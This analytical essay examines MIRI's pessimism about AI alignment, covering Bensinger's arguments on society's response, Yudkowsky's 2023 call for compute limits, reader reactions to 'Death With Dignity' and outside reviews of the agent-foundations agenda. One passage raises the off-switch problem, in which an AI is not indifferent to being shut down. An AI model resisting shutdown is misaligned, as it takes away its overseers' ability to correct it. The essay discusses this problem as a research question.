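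Stefan Schubert, a researcher who writes about effective altruism, noted that nine of the ten reasons were about AI and only one was about society's response. He thought this made sense in a warning, which aims to produce a response. But anyone predicting what will happen has to take that response into account.

In *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, Bensinger argued that his prediction of ruin depended on strong claims about AI but only weak claims about people. One of the weak claims was that if 50 random large AI companies could use dangerous AGI, at least one would. Another was that humanity isn't a sane, coordinated agent that consistently increases its efforts to match a problem's importance and difficulty.

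The claim about 50 companies could be true even if each company were unlikely to use dangerous AGI. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of using it, the chance that at least one would is 92 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). With only five companies, the chance would be 23 per cent. The companies' decisions also wouldn't be independent if a single law applied to all of them. Bensinger's claim is easy to accept only if dangerous AGI first becomes available to many companies, and whether that happens depends partly on society.

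Bensinger didn't think his claim about humanity as a whole required a detailed theory of politics. He quoted an exchange in which Yudkowsky said he had no specific predictions about governments. Yudkowsky was only sceptical of political events that would go better than any ever had, such as the United States and China cooperating deeply on AI before it had caused any disasters. Bensinger added that a strategy needs many things to go right together, so people can doubt that it will succeed without knowing which one will go wrong. He also argued that a sane world would start work too early and leave itself plenty of spare time, and that we would already have noticed if we lived in one.

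He had said little about society in his list because he first needed to explain what kind of response the danger required. People who think alignment is easy won't worry that few researchers are working on it.

The deployment problem is how to use or withhold the first powerful AI so that nobody else's AI causes a catastrophe. Bensinger treated it as separate from society's response. Moskovitz objected that it was part of that response, because it depends on regulation, safety testing, competition between developers, pressure on their leaders, and what they choose to publish.

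Bensinger conceded much of this. He agreed that the deployment problem depends on claims about both AI and people. For example, two people might disagree about how readily Larry Page or Mark Zuckerberg would put the world at risk, and therefore about whether a careful project would have 8 months or 12 to carry out a pivotal act. He also allowed that the difficulty of alignment might depend partly on society, since it depends on what people need the AI to do. In a note about the title of *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, he suggested a longer but clearer version, in which the argument rested mostly on the alignment and deployment problems being difficult or strange and did not need strong claims about society.

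Bensinger's point about confidence remains reasonable after these concessions, but the technical and social causes can no longer be cleanly separated. Most people would agree that humanity isn't perfectly coordinated, but the deployment problem also depends on how many developers will get dangerous AI and how quickly, and people may well disagree about that.

Schubert objected that whether AI causes a disaster depends on how society responds, which is uncertain, so whether one will happen is uncertain too. Bensinger agreed there was a tension, and called uncertainty about society one of the largest reasons he still had any hope. But he thought humanity needed to do something so difficult, or so unlike anything it had done before, that even without knowing the details he could be fairly confident it would fail. He would still expect catastrophe even if a panic delayed superintelligence by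 20 years.

Suppose there is an even chance that governments will ban dangerous AI research, and the chance of disaster is 95 per cent without a ban. If a ban would reduce that chance only to 85 per cent, the overall chance of disaster is 90 per cent, even though nobody knows what governments will do. If a ban would reduce it to 30 per cent, the overall chance is about 63 per cent.

Schubert's conclusion follows only if some fairly likely response would greatly reduce the danger. Bensinger doubted this mainly because he thought alignment and deployment were so hard. He also wrote that people have far better evidence about how well nations coordinate than about how hard alignment is. That is a good reason to accept his modest claims about society, but it also means his prediction depends most on the claims with the poorest evidence.

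### What Yudkowsky asked governments to do

Yudkowsky's TIME article of March 2023, listed on the magazine's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* page as "The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough", appeared a few weeks before this argument. The open letter had asked for a six-month pause. Yudkowsky replied that AI had taken more than 60 years to get from the first ideas to its current abilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take at least half as long.

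He wanted governments to shut down the large computer clusters that companies use to train the most powerful AI systems. He also wanted them to limit how much computing power anyone could use for training, lower the limit as algorithms improved, and track every GPU sold. There would be no exceptions for militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster of its own, he thought the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. He also thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

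In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky dismissed help from governments that were unwilling to start nuclear wars over AI. In 2023 he asked governments to accept the risk of nuclear war, which would take a level of coordination he had earlier treated as implausible. He may still have thought that ordinary cooperation would achieve little.

Yudkowsky seemed slightly more hopeful about the public. When a guest in the chat suggested making people afraid of AI research, another participant remarked that lack of public support had probably slowed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that public fear is powerful but nobody can control where it goes, and that officials might use it as a reason to build their own AGI first. By 2023, friends had told him that when people outside the industry heard about the danger of extinction, they suggested that maybe nobody should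 build AGI. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because it was saner than what he had heard inside the industry for 20 years.

Nothing on Yudkowsky's list needed a scientific breakthrough, so the article implied that governments could act if they chose to. Their failure to do so would then be one cause of any later disaster. But he wrote that he would regard such a policy change as a miracle, and that it would give humanity only a chance. Bensinger understood him to mean that humanity would probably still be in enormous danger, though its chance of survival might rise above 10 per cent. Bensinger also said Yudkowsky thought governments were unlikely to make the change but saw no markedly more hopeful alternative. MIRI later turned to policy.

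Some readers thought the plan was reckless. One, who put the chance of disaster below 20 per cent, wrote that bombing Chinese data centres would be suicidal. Another replied that even a 15 per cent risk of extinction should make people drastically more afraid of AGI than of nuclear war. People who disagree this much about the danger will also disagree about whether governments that refuse such measures are failing or being sensible.

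### Society's response by 2026

By 2026, society had done more about AI. Laboratories had paused some of their own work, there were public calls to pace frontier AI development, and leading AI companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. These steps are evidence against the cynical view Moskovitz had read into MIRI's argument, that nobody would give up anything to reduce the risk. They fit better with Yudkowsky's 2021 note about leaders who would rather coordinate than destroy the world.

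It has much less bearing on Bensinger's weak claims. He said only that at least one of 50 companies would not hold back. A company that pauses voluntarily can also choose to resume, and a voluntary agreement does little to restrain a developer who refuses to join. Bensinger would be proved wrong only if governments stopped every developer who might use dangerous AGI, including unwilling ones in other countries, with time to spare.

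But claims this weak easily turn out to be true. Even people who expect AI to go well would have predicted that humanity would not be perfectly coordinated in 2026, so Bensinger gets little credit for saying so, and it is little evidence for his expectation of disaster. The pauses matter more to Moskovitz's question of how hard deployment will be. Their value depends on whether less careful developers catch up during them, as Yudkowsky feared, and on whether researchers use the extra time to make real progress on alignment.

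## Why did many readers conclude that the research had been misguided?

In their pessimistic statements, MIRI's leaders blamed the difficulty of alignment, the shortage of time, other researchers and society much more often than their own choice of research. Many readers still concluded that MIRI had been doing the wrong research. The evidence comes mostly from online comments, which help explain how people reached that conclusion but can't reliably show how many did.

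### A thread about agent foundations

After the December 2020 update, a LessWrong user posted the question *What Are Some Alternative Approaches to Understanding Agency/Intelligence?* The user wrote that MIRI had apparently "given up on their current mainline approach" and was trying to work out what to do next. The question originally used the term "agent foundations", but after Bensinger's correction the user changed the wording and noted that the term could be read broadly or narrowly.

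Soares had said that one project had largely failed, and he had left the cause open. The user concluded that MIRI had abandoned its main approach. People can abandon a sound approach because it is too slow, so this is not quite a claim that the agenda failed. But the user also wrote that ways to make progress were "by no means" limited to "the mathematical analysis of thought experiments". That phrase describes the 2014 agenda much better than the project Soares had given up on, for which MIRI had hired engineers and written software. So the user may have meant the term broadly and still have pictured the wrong research.

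Some answers in the thread first called *What are some alternative approaches to agent foundations* went further. One person argued that agent foundations is very hard to do right, so the difficulties so far were a reason to go back and check that the philosophical foundations were solid. Another suggestion was to study optimisation in the real world instead of idealised agents, because researchers would have plenty of data to test their ideas on.

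The failure Soares reported was in the newer, private project, and in the same update Bourgon praised two pieces of public theoretical work. The update therefore contained no evidence that the older agenda rested on bad philosophy, though checking the foundations is sensible after any failure.

### Shimi's protest

Adam Shimi's protest in November 2021, in a comment he labelled a rant, was angrier. He was replying to the chat transcript in which Yudkowsky had said that almost everyone in the field was avoiding the hard problems. Shimi wrote that some of the first and brightest thinkers on alignment had followed their own "nerd-sniping", slang for dropping everything else to work on an interesting puzzle. When they realised that they weren't making progress, he wrote, their response was more to "declare everyone was still full of it" than to change course. He also complained that MIRI had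 a record of choosing research agendas with only a very indirect impact on alignment.

Yudkowsky had been claiming that the alignment field had failed. Shimi inferred that MIRI's own agenda had failed and that its leaders were now projecting the failure onto everyone else. He was also offended by Yudkowsky's remark that a vast amount of the field's work seemed "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". He took "fake" to mean that researchers were knowingly pretending to work on alignment.

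Bensinger answered that, as he understood Yudkowsky, no one's work, including MIRI's, had made much difference relative to the size of the challenge. He thought Shimi was arguing about how to rank different kinds of research, while Yudkowsky was saying that all of it together was far too little.

Shimi's own examples support Bensinger on this. When asked for promising work, Shimi listed five lines of research. Yudkowsky had already praised two of the researchers, Christiano and Armstrong. He had liked a post by a third, Wentworth, enough to ask Bensinger to publicise it in MIRI's newsletter. The fourth, Hubinger, worked at MIRI. That left only some work on language models by EleutherAI, an independent research group. Shimi and Yudkowsky had fairly similar tastes, but Shimi thought research of this kind might solve the problem and Yudkowsky did not.

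Shimi had also accused MIRI of contempt for experiments and for anything other than decision theory and logic. Bensinger called this obviously false and pointed to the software experiments in MIRI's newer research.

Rohin Shah then told Bensinger that Bensinger was not picturing very well how MIRI looked from outside. Shah could see many public results about decision theory and logic. He knew of a machine learning agenda, but MIRI had given it a lower priority and the people working on it had left. He also knew that a private agenda involved Haskell programmers, but little else about it, and said it might have been similar to the logic work he had already seen. Shah did not particularly agree with Shimi, but he wasn't surprised that someone could honestly believe what Shimi had written.

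Shah was much better informed than most readers, so if he could not tell how the 2017 research differed from MIRI's older work, few people outside MIRI could have. Even the facts he did have were easy to misinterpret. Someone who had worked on the machine-learning agenda joined the discussion to explain that they had left MIRI for personal reasons, not as an indictment of it.

### What Shimi took back

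Richard Ngo persuaded Shimi to apologise, and Shimi did so at length. He wrote that his comments had been needlessly aggressive, uncharitable and too concerned with status. He now thought Yudkowsky had meant that researchers were going through the motions of trying to solve alignment, not that they were deliberately faking it. He was also sorry that his tone had made it harder for MIRI's staff to share their views, which was what he most wanted from them.

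He apologised for bringing MIRI's choice of agenda into the argument, since it had little to do with his complaint about Yudkowsky. But he did not say that the agenda had been a good one, and he wrote that it still mattered to talk about "what is and was the right choice". The apology was therefore not a retraction of his criticism of MIRI's research.

Shimi also complained that MIRI's work gave newcomers the impression that they needed advanced mathematics to contribute, and this complaint did not depend on what Yudkowsky had meant. He had mentored three people who cared about alignment and believed this, and he had to convince them that it was true only for a few very specific projects. He acknowledged that MIRI may never have told anyone this, but its best-known papers were full of mathematics. In the apology he was less sure that the impression was a bad thing, since perhaps newcomers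 ought to ask whether the work they find comfortable is the work that matters.

A later commenter called the apology "an unhealthy obeisance" and argued that anger was a rational response because Yudkowsky often writes in a way that lowers the standing of people who disagree with him. This may help explain why readers looked for a motive behind Yudkowsky's pessimism, since people who feel insulted by a judgement are more likely to ask what the person making it gains from it.

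Another participant distinguished more clearly than most between the value of the research and the reasons for Yudkowsky's pessimism. This person shared the impression that the agent foundations agenda was not that important, but did not think this proved that his pessimism was "just a face-saving strategy". People very often work on something that later turns out not to matter much, and the commenter trusted them more if they could admit it and move on.

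### A reader surprised by the word "failed"

In 2022 Bensinger himself used the word more broadly than Soares had. In comments on an old draft by Yudkowsky that MIRI had released, he wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares felt "their past alignment research efforts failed" and that they knew of no new direction promising enough to focus on.

This surprised a reader called Mitchell, who had thought the core of MIRI's strategy was something like coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's informal attempt to define what people ultimately want so that an AI could pursue it. He took logical induction and the new decision theories to be technical parts of that project. He also believed MIRI's approach started from how human brains make decisions. As far as he knew, all of this was still in progress and had not "hit a dead end".

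Bensinger replied that MIRI's research was not about extrapolated volition, which he thought humanity should leave until it was out of immediate danger. MIRI hoped that logical induction, which was not a theory of the human brain, was a step towards understanding problem-solving in general. That understanding would matter even if people could not use logical induction themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares had left the older programmes because progress was too slow, but some MIRI researchers continued them.

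Bensinger was therefore claiming that there was too little time, while Mitchell took him to mean that the research had reached a dead end, which is closer to agenda failure. Mitchell disagreed with that conclusion and thought better of the research than MIRI's leaders did. But it was a natural way to read Bensinger's words. When an engineer reports that a bridge design failed, most people assume that the design was flawed, not that the builders ran out of time.

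### Reactions to "Death With Dignity"

By April 2022, readers had seen several months of pessimistic conversations. One reader told Bensinger they had gathered that Yudkowsky and Soares did not think MIRI's work of the last few years would succeed, had no sense of where to go next, and gave most other approaches almost no chance. This was a fair summary. The reader wondered whether MIRI's strategy had become temporarily incoherent, and thought a significant minority of other readers had also found that plausible. The reader asked whether researchers were supposed to give up or come and work for MIRI if every approach was going to fail, and wrote that some people felt they had been "hung out to dry".

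In the "Death With Dignity" post, Yudkowsky mostly said that the problem was hard, and he put some of the blame on society. Many readers came away with the vaguer impression that MIRI no longer knew what it was doing. In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, Bensinger listed possible interpretations and said which were true.

| Possible reading of the post | Bensinger's answer |
|---|---|
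| MIRI's research leaders, weighted by their influence on decisions, mostly think humanity's chance of success is very low, and will act accordingly | True, though not very different from much of MIRI's past |
| Everyone on the research team puts the chance of success below about 5 per cent | False |
| MIRI will require its researchers to think in terms of "death with dignity" | False |
| MIRI has given up on reducing the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival | False |
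| MIRI will refuse to become more hopeful if the situation improves | False |

Bensinger's list did not include the reading that MIRI's research had been misguided, so somebody who believed that could have accepted the whole list without changing their mind. Bensinger thought Yudkowsky wrote the post because Yudkowsky and Soares had gone from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier", had become less sure which actions would help most, and had come to put more hope in candid conversation across the wider community. Their uncertainty about what to do next is compatible with either a flawed agenda or a problem that was too hard for them.

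According to Bensinger, Soares once gave humanity a double-digit percentage chance of success. A conference in Puerto Rico had impressed him with its spirit of cooperation and with how well some important people seemed to understand the problem. He lowered his estimate when the political situation got worse, and again when he decided that those people understood the problem less well than he had thought. On this account, his estimates changed with his opinion of other people, not with the progress of MIRI's research, so readers who treat each new pessimistic estimate as a judgment of the research agenda will sometimes be wrong.

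### Five answers to a survey

Bensinger disputed the claim that everyone on the research team was almost certain of failure by citing the five responses to a survey he had run about a year before. The answers to its second question were 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent. He did not repeat the question in his comment. He was using the figures as evidence about the chance of success, so they must be estimates of the chance of a bad outcome, but how to read them depends on what the question counted as a bad outcome.

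If the question covered every way humanity might fail, the same five researchers put the chance of success at 34, 30, 30, 4 and 2 per cent. Three of those estimates are far more hopeful than the reading Bensinger rejected, and the other two are consistent with it. If the question covered only some of the ways humanity might fail, their overall estimates of success could be lower.

Five people are a small sample, and they had chosen to answer. Bensinger warned that they might be much more pessimistic or much more optimistic than their colleagues, although he did not think the range of views had changed much in the year since. Even so, one exception is enough to show that Yudkowsky and Soares were not speaking for the whole staff. Bensinger also wrote that MIRI's researchers did not need the two men's approval to choose a research direction, so others at MIRI could disagree and carry on with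 research in which the two had lost hope.

We can't tell from the survey whether any of the five thought MIRI had chosen the wrong research. A researcher might put the chance of disaster at 98 per cent and still consider MIRI's agenda the best available. Another might say 66 per cent because they had hopes for someone else's agenda, even if they thought MIRI's was a waste of time.

### Hopelessness as the message

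Some people understood Yudkowsky's argument but worried about how others would take it. Jeffrey Ladish, who wrote *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, pointed out that "dying with dignity" usually refers to terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. He found the phrase depressing, though he thought Yudkowsky's strategy was the same as his own. In the discussion, he said that a leading alignment researcher had told him the day before that Yudkowsky's constant talk of plans failing had hurt their motivation.

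Ladish preferred a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly can look for the few draws that could still win, called "outs", and play as if one of them will come. Commenters objected that a card player can often work out what the outs are, but nobody knows what they are for AI. They added that people who think they have found the only out may do something reckless. One commenter defended Yudkowsky's phrase because, when every plan seems to have a zero chance of success, people may still be able to tell which is more dignified and so choose the better one.

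The worry persisted after the joke. A commenter on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* feared that a "miasma of generalized hopelessness" would make people less likely to attempt original research. Believing that no research will help is different from believing that MIRI's questions were wrong, but a student who believes either is unlikely to spend years working on those questions.

### What made the statements easy to misread

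Names caused much of the misunderstanding. "Agent foundations" could refer to the 2014 agenda, to the later list of puzzles about embedded agency, or to almost any basic research on agents. Bensinger said that "agency foundations" might have been a better term, since MIRI wanted to understand how agency works and did not want the first powerful AI systems to be agents in every sense. That term would have removed one misunderstanding about MIRI's aim, but it would not have helped readers tell the older research from the newer.

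Secrecy made this worse. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that in some research areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried, what failed, or how. When people heard that MIRI's research had failed, they naturally thought of the research they had seen, so they blamed the published papers on logic and decision theory for the failure of a project that almost nobody outside MIRI could have described.

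According to the same list, Yudkowsky had linked to some papers on corrigibility and labelled them as failed. So MIRI's leaders applied the word to a private project, to one of the public problems and, in Bensinger's summary, to their past efforts in general. Failing to solve corrigibility is quite different evidence from failing to replace gradient descent, but someone who kept seeing the word, without being told each time what had failed, could reasonably have taken it as a judgement on all of MIRI's work.

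Many readers also drew this conclusion because the people who judged MIRI's work were the same people who forecast the end of the world. If someone outside MIRI had made that forecast, readers would probably have asked about the evidence for it. It sounded like disappointment because it came from a man whose organisation had just given up its main project. Readers were partly right to see a connection, since Yudkowsky and Soares did base their view of the problem partly on their own failed attempts to solve it.

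MIRI also published its conclusion before most of the argument. Bensinger described the November 2021 transcript as more like a preface, and said that MIRI's next topic would be why people like Yudkowsky think alignment is hard. Wentworth replied to Shimi that Yudkowsky had spent several years writing a long series of essays, the Sequences, to explain how he thinks, but conceded that they contain no specific critique of prosaic alignment. A researcher who wanted to know why their project was doomed would have had to work it out from general lessons about reasoning. The conversations MIRI published afterwards contained more of the argument, but they were so long and complicated that, as one reader pointed out, the blogger Scott Alexander had summarised only one of them.

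The joke title of the April 2022 post added to the confusion. Bensinger admitted that the title did not really make sense, since neither a high estimate of doom nor a way of coping with it is a strategy. He thought the only other joke was the answer to the last question, in which Yudkowsky half-pretended that the rest of the post was a joke. The reader he was talking to replied that if this was Bensinger's best guess, it was no surprise that others were confused.

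### Where the readers had a point

In the December 2020 update, Soares himself raised the possibility that the theory behind the 2017 project was flawed, alongside poor execution and the difficulty of the subject. Critics who concluded from the update that the theory might be wrong had understood him correctly. They were mistaken if they treated this as his settled view or extended it to the 2014 agenda. Bensinger's corrections were mostly about which research MIRI was scaling back and how slowly it had progressed, and he did not give readers a reason to think that the theory was sound.

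Other readers had formed their opinion independently of MIRI's pessimism. One commenter in the Shimi discussion had looked at work on decision theory and related subjects and found none of it useful for the problems he cared about. He thought the researchers might have been distracted by interesting puzzles, but allowed that they might have good reasons he had never tried to understand. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is less cautious and expresses deep scepticism that such abstract work will help. Pointing out that MIRI never admitted to choosing the wrong research does not answer these critics, because they could have held the same view even if Yudkowsky and Soares had been hopeful.

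## What evidence is there, apart from these statements, that the foundational agenda was misguided?

Some critics rejected MIRI's research without relying on its leaders' pessimism, so their case needs other evidence. The fact that alignment is still unsolved is poor evidence by itself against the agenda MIRI set out in 2014, because the research was unlikely to succeed even if the agenda was sound.

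The harder alignment is, the less the agenda's failure counts as evidence that it was unsound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer is initially 50 per cent confident that the agenda was sound, and that an unsound agenda always fails. If alignment is so hard that even a sound agenda would fail 95 per cent of the time, the failure lowers the observer's confidence only to about 49 per cent (0.475 divided by 0.975). If a sound agenda would fail 40 per cent of the time, confidence falls to about 29 per cent (0.2 divided by 0.7). Yudkowsky, who thinks alignment is very hard, should therefore hardly count the failure against the agenda, while Pope, who expects ordinary engineering problems, should count it heavily.

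When the problem is very hard, intermediate results matter more. Suppose a sound agenda has a 60 per cent chance of impressing independent experts within a few years, and an unsound one has a 20 per cent chance. If the experts are unimpressed, an observer who thought the agenda had a 49 per cent chance of being sound should lower that to about 32 per cent, a much bigger fall than the lack of a solution caused. But if a sound agenda had only a 30 per cent chance of impressing them, the observer should lower it only to about 45 per cent.

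Experts did examine MIRI's work in 2016, and MIRI warned in advance that they probably would not be impressed.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, was considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It asked MIRI to name its five most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff. All five belonged to the part of the agenda that MIRI called highly reliable agent design. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was about how a system can reason about computations like its own.

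Christiano, Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, took part as technical advisers. Two of them reviewed each of the first four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Logical induction was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, reviewed it. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

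Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers thought an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce a similar amount in one to three years, and that a supervised student would have done substantially more. The main exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about a theorem prover (a program that checks mathematical proofs) reasoning about itself. Its only outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work.

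The advisers also generally did not believe that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if somebody used deep learning, the training of large neural networks, to build transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy concluded that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it might fund, but it called this conclusion particularly tentative and gave MIRI $500,000.

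Slow progress could mean that MIRI was doing the research badly or that the problems were hard. The advisers' remark about supervision suggests they blamed it partly on how the research was done. Their doubts about relevance are more direct evidence against the agenda, because more productive researchers would not have made an irrelevant theory useful.

The choice of advisers may have affected the result. A commenter later pointed out that all four either had a background in machine learning or favoured a machine-learning approach to alignment, and named several people outside MIRI who knew its research well, including Armstrong and Kosoy. Another commenter replied that Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning. He knew the research well, and Open Philanthropy reported that he tended to be the most optimistic of its advisers about it. A reader who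 mistrusts the panel should therefore give his opinion more weight, which would make the result more favourable to MIRI.

### Did MIRI's warning excuse the reviews?

*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) includes forecasts Soares made before the reviews. For one of the papers on logical uncertainty, he gave a 20 per cent chance that an outside reviewer would call it "good", 60 per cent for "meh" and 20 per cent for "bad". He expected the advisers to be harsher on its importance for AI risk, with a 45 per cent chance of "bad". MIRI had also told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress, unless they had time for much more discussion.

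The forecast was mostly right, which is a reason to take the warning seriously. If sound research of this kind rarely impresses outsiders, the observer in the example should drop only to 45 per cent, rather than 32. But a group working on the wrong questions could make the same forecast and be just as accurate. The warning therefore makes the reviews weaker evidence against MIRI, but it isn't evidence in MIRI's favour.

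Soares was wrong about some details. He gave the theorem-prover paper only a 10 per cent chance of a good outside review, but it got the best one. He also said he would be quite surprised if anybody called another paper's result incorrect, but a reviewer found several problems in its proofs. Soares accepted that one proof was "a bit lax", and the paper's co-author Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

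He agreed that two of the papers were not very compelling on their own. One gave a way to respect logical relations between mathematical claims, such as the rule that two incompatible claims can't both be probable. The other gave a way to learn from patterns, so that a reasoner who has seen many digits of π would consider each digit about equally likely to come next. The simple methods for doing these two things conflicted, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction. So the reviewers judged each paper separately, while MIRI valued the two mainly for what they produced together.

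### What were the papers for?

Several reviewers doubted that the agenda's self-trust problem would ever affect a real AI. One expected real agents to reason with rules of thumb and use logic only when it helped. Soares replied that building practical AI out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal", and that MIRI used logic because it was the simplest setting in which to study logical uncertainty. He also argued that if a rule of thumb approximates an ideal that doesn't work, the rule probably won't work very well either.

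Another reviewer preferred research like the work on double Q-learning. Q-learning is a popular way to train an AI by trial and error, but it systematically overestimates how good the AI's situation is. Double Q-learning corrects this, and it improved the performance of modern systems. Soares thought this work was useful but expected the machine-learning field to do it without MIRI.

Yudkowsky defended the research as progress in conceptual clarity. His example was an AI with an off switch. At first, people joke that it might be dangerous to be the person holding the switch. Then someone realises that nobody knows how to make an AI indifferent to being switched off. Researchers might next solve the problem for an imaginary computer with unlimited computing power, and much later in a form that works with real machine learning. He thought most of the benefit came from stating such problems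 clearly and finding simple ideas, and that the complicated mathematics would not carry over to real AI.

A reader of Dewey's later assessment compared a theory of agents to temporal logic, which helps programmers avoid the mistakes they often make when several processes have to change the same data. Temporal logic lets them state exactly what they want, such as that every process waiting for a resource will eventually get it. It doesn't cover the program's memory use or what users see on the screen. A theory of agents might help AI designers in the same way without being a design for an AI.

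This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody could run MIRI's algorithms on a real computer. But MIRI did hope to learn how to design an AI. One of the main challenges it listed in its agenda was finding an agent architecture that reliably pursues its objectives, which MIRI said required theoretical knowledge of how to design agents.

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call the approach one of the most controversial and ambitious in AI safety. Part of the controversy comes from the two ways it might help. An exact theory might let people build an AI they understand, while a less exact one might still make researchers less confused, so that they notice and fix problems in somebody else's AI. MIRI could have reduced confusion in this way without finding an exact theory, but outsiders would have found it hard to tell.

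### The 2017 grant

A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years. The main new evidence was a machine-learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction. The researcher was interested in AI safety and was generally considered outstanding in the field. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was so excited about MIRI's research.

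On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical that the research was valuable. But it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, given how different the research was from other work. It also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had since made several others in the field.

So the larger grant is modest evidence for the agenda. A critic later complained that Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more than seven times as much money with a far shorter explanation, which relied on one anonymous reviewer. Still, the worry was that there were no enthusiastic experts, so even one is some evidence.

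The award also came just as MIRI was changing direction. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), a page from the foundation behind the grant, dates the award to October 2017. The grant's three years therefore covered nearly all of the private programme that MIRI declared a failure in December 2020, and a good review of logical induction was weak evidence of how that programme would turn out.

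### Dewey's odds

Dewey (2017) gave the most detailed outside assessment in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they had a description of what it was doing that made them confident in it, but he doubted that MIRI's research would supply that description.

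| Claim | Dewey's credence |
|---|---|
| The research will apply to advanced AI systems | About 25 per cent |
| Mature research of this kind would significantly help people build aligned AI, if they did little other alignment research | About 20 per cent |
| It would significantly help, given the other research people are likely to do | About 10 per cent |
| Other research, especially training AI to reason as people do, is more promising | About 75 per cent |

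His main doubt was whether the theory would apply. If it can help only when it applies, his first two numbers imply that a mature theory that did apply would have an 80 per cent chance of helping (0.20 divided by 0.25).

Dewey looked for cases where a complete theory of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in an actual AI system, and found none. The closest example was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that would need unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him AIXI had inspired their work, but MIRI hoped for much more than inspiration. He also thought a practical approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive.

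Soares replied in the discussion that AIXI had had little influence because it mostly combined ideas that the field already used. He preferred to compare MIRI's research with the basic theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, and pointed out that machine-learning researchers still use Bayesian arguments to justify their methods. He also compared early mistakes in AI design to a 1970s decision about how the C programming language should mark the end of text, which still causes security holes. These examples show that basic theory can be very useful and that choices made without it may cause problems for a long time, but they don't show whether MIRI had found the right theory to work on.

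Dewey also expected that more AI researchers would support the work if it were very promising. He considered whether MIRI's unusual style and its position outside universities had put them off. But academics had taken up other problems that MIRI proposed, such as corrigibility, so he doubted that style was the main reason. He admitted that decision theory was a problem for his argument, because he was fairly sure that MIRI had made a very significant advance there, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. His confidence in the advance came mostly from conversations with a few philosophers who had evaluated it seriously.

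His preferred alternative was to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He based this largely on Christiano's ideas, and one commenter objected that those ideas might look better only because far fewer people had criticised them. Christiano answered that his approach was easier to criticise than MIRI's because he was already writing code. He also expected MIRI's approach to have many of the same problems.

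An agenda with a 10 per cent chance of helping isn't necessarily misguided. Dewey thought the work should continue and that MIRI was about the right size for it. One reader replied that if research had a 10 per cent chance of being instrumental in saving humanity, everyone available should work on it. In the forum thread *Daniel Dewey on MIRI’s Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, another reader quoted an argument that AI safety needs a portfolio of approaches and that MIRI relied on assumptions nobody else was exploring.

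MIRI's leaders, however, saw the agenda as much more than one useful line of research among many. As Dewey understood them, they thought a catastrophe was very likely without significant progress on these problems. His assessment counts against that belief, but it supports having somebody do the research.

### Is there a simple theory to find?

Richard Ngo raised a more basic objection in 2018. He thought many people around MIRI treated intelligence like momentum, which physicists can define with an equation and prove things about. He called this attitude "realism about rationality". He suspected that intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness, which biologists can't define this way because it depends on almost everything about an organism's body and environment. His reason was that intelligence is messy in people, animals and neural networks.

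If Ngo was right, MIRI may have been searching for something that doesn't exist, which would clearly be a failure of its research agenda.

MIRI researcher Abram Demski replied that he also thought rationality was closer to fitness. But he argued that biologists had found a theory of evolution, and that it was worth having even though nobody can calculate an animal's fitness exactly. Another agent foundations researcher said they did not believe in one true decision theory, and that they worked on the subject because AI safety seemed fairly hopeless while people were still so confused about intelligence and agency.

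One critic answered that people can build complicated things only on very precise ideas. A programmer can add two numbers in Python without thinking about the machine code, because the addition practically always works. A rough theory of rationality would not be reliable enough to build on in this way. The critic also argued that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study what happens when an animal takes one, not evolutionary fitness. Demski replied that computer security experts can become confident without an exact model of every attacker if they have an argument that depends on only a few very likely assumptions.

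Demski shared the critic's doubt that a theory would arrive soon enough to affect real AI systems. But he was so pessimistic about aligning AI without one that he worked on the assumption that it would arrive in time. That may be a sensible way to choose a project, but it means that even a defender of the agenda expected the theory to arrive too late.

Ngo later wrote that he had come to hold something very close to the view he had criticised. In the discussion of his *What just happened* (2026), a critic argued that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those in physics. Ngo asked whether anyone before Newton would have expected a law as simple as F = ma, or anyone before Darwin a theory as simple as evolution. He argued that a subject we don't understand yet looks much the same as one that really is messy.

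This is a good reason not to give up on finding a theory just because the subject looks messy. But Ngo chose his examples from fields in which somebody did find a simple theory, and he admitted that nobody had found one in some other fields. His examples are a poor guide to the odds of finding one.

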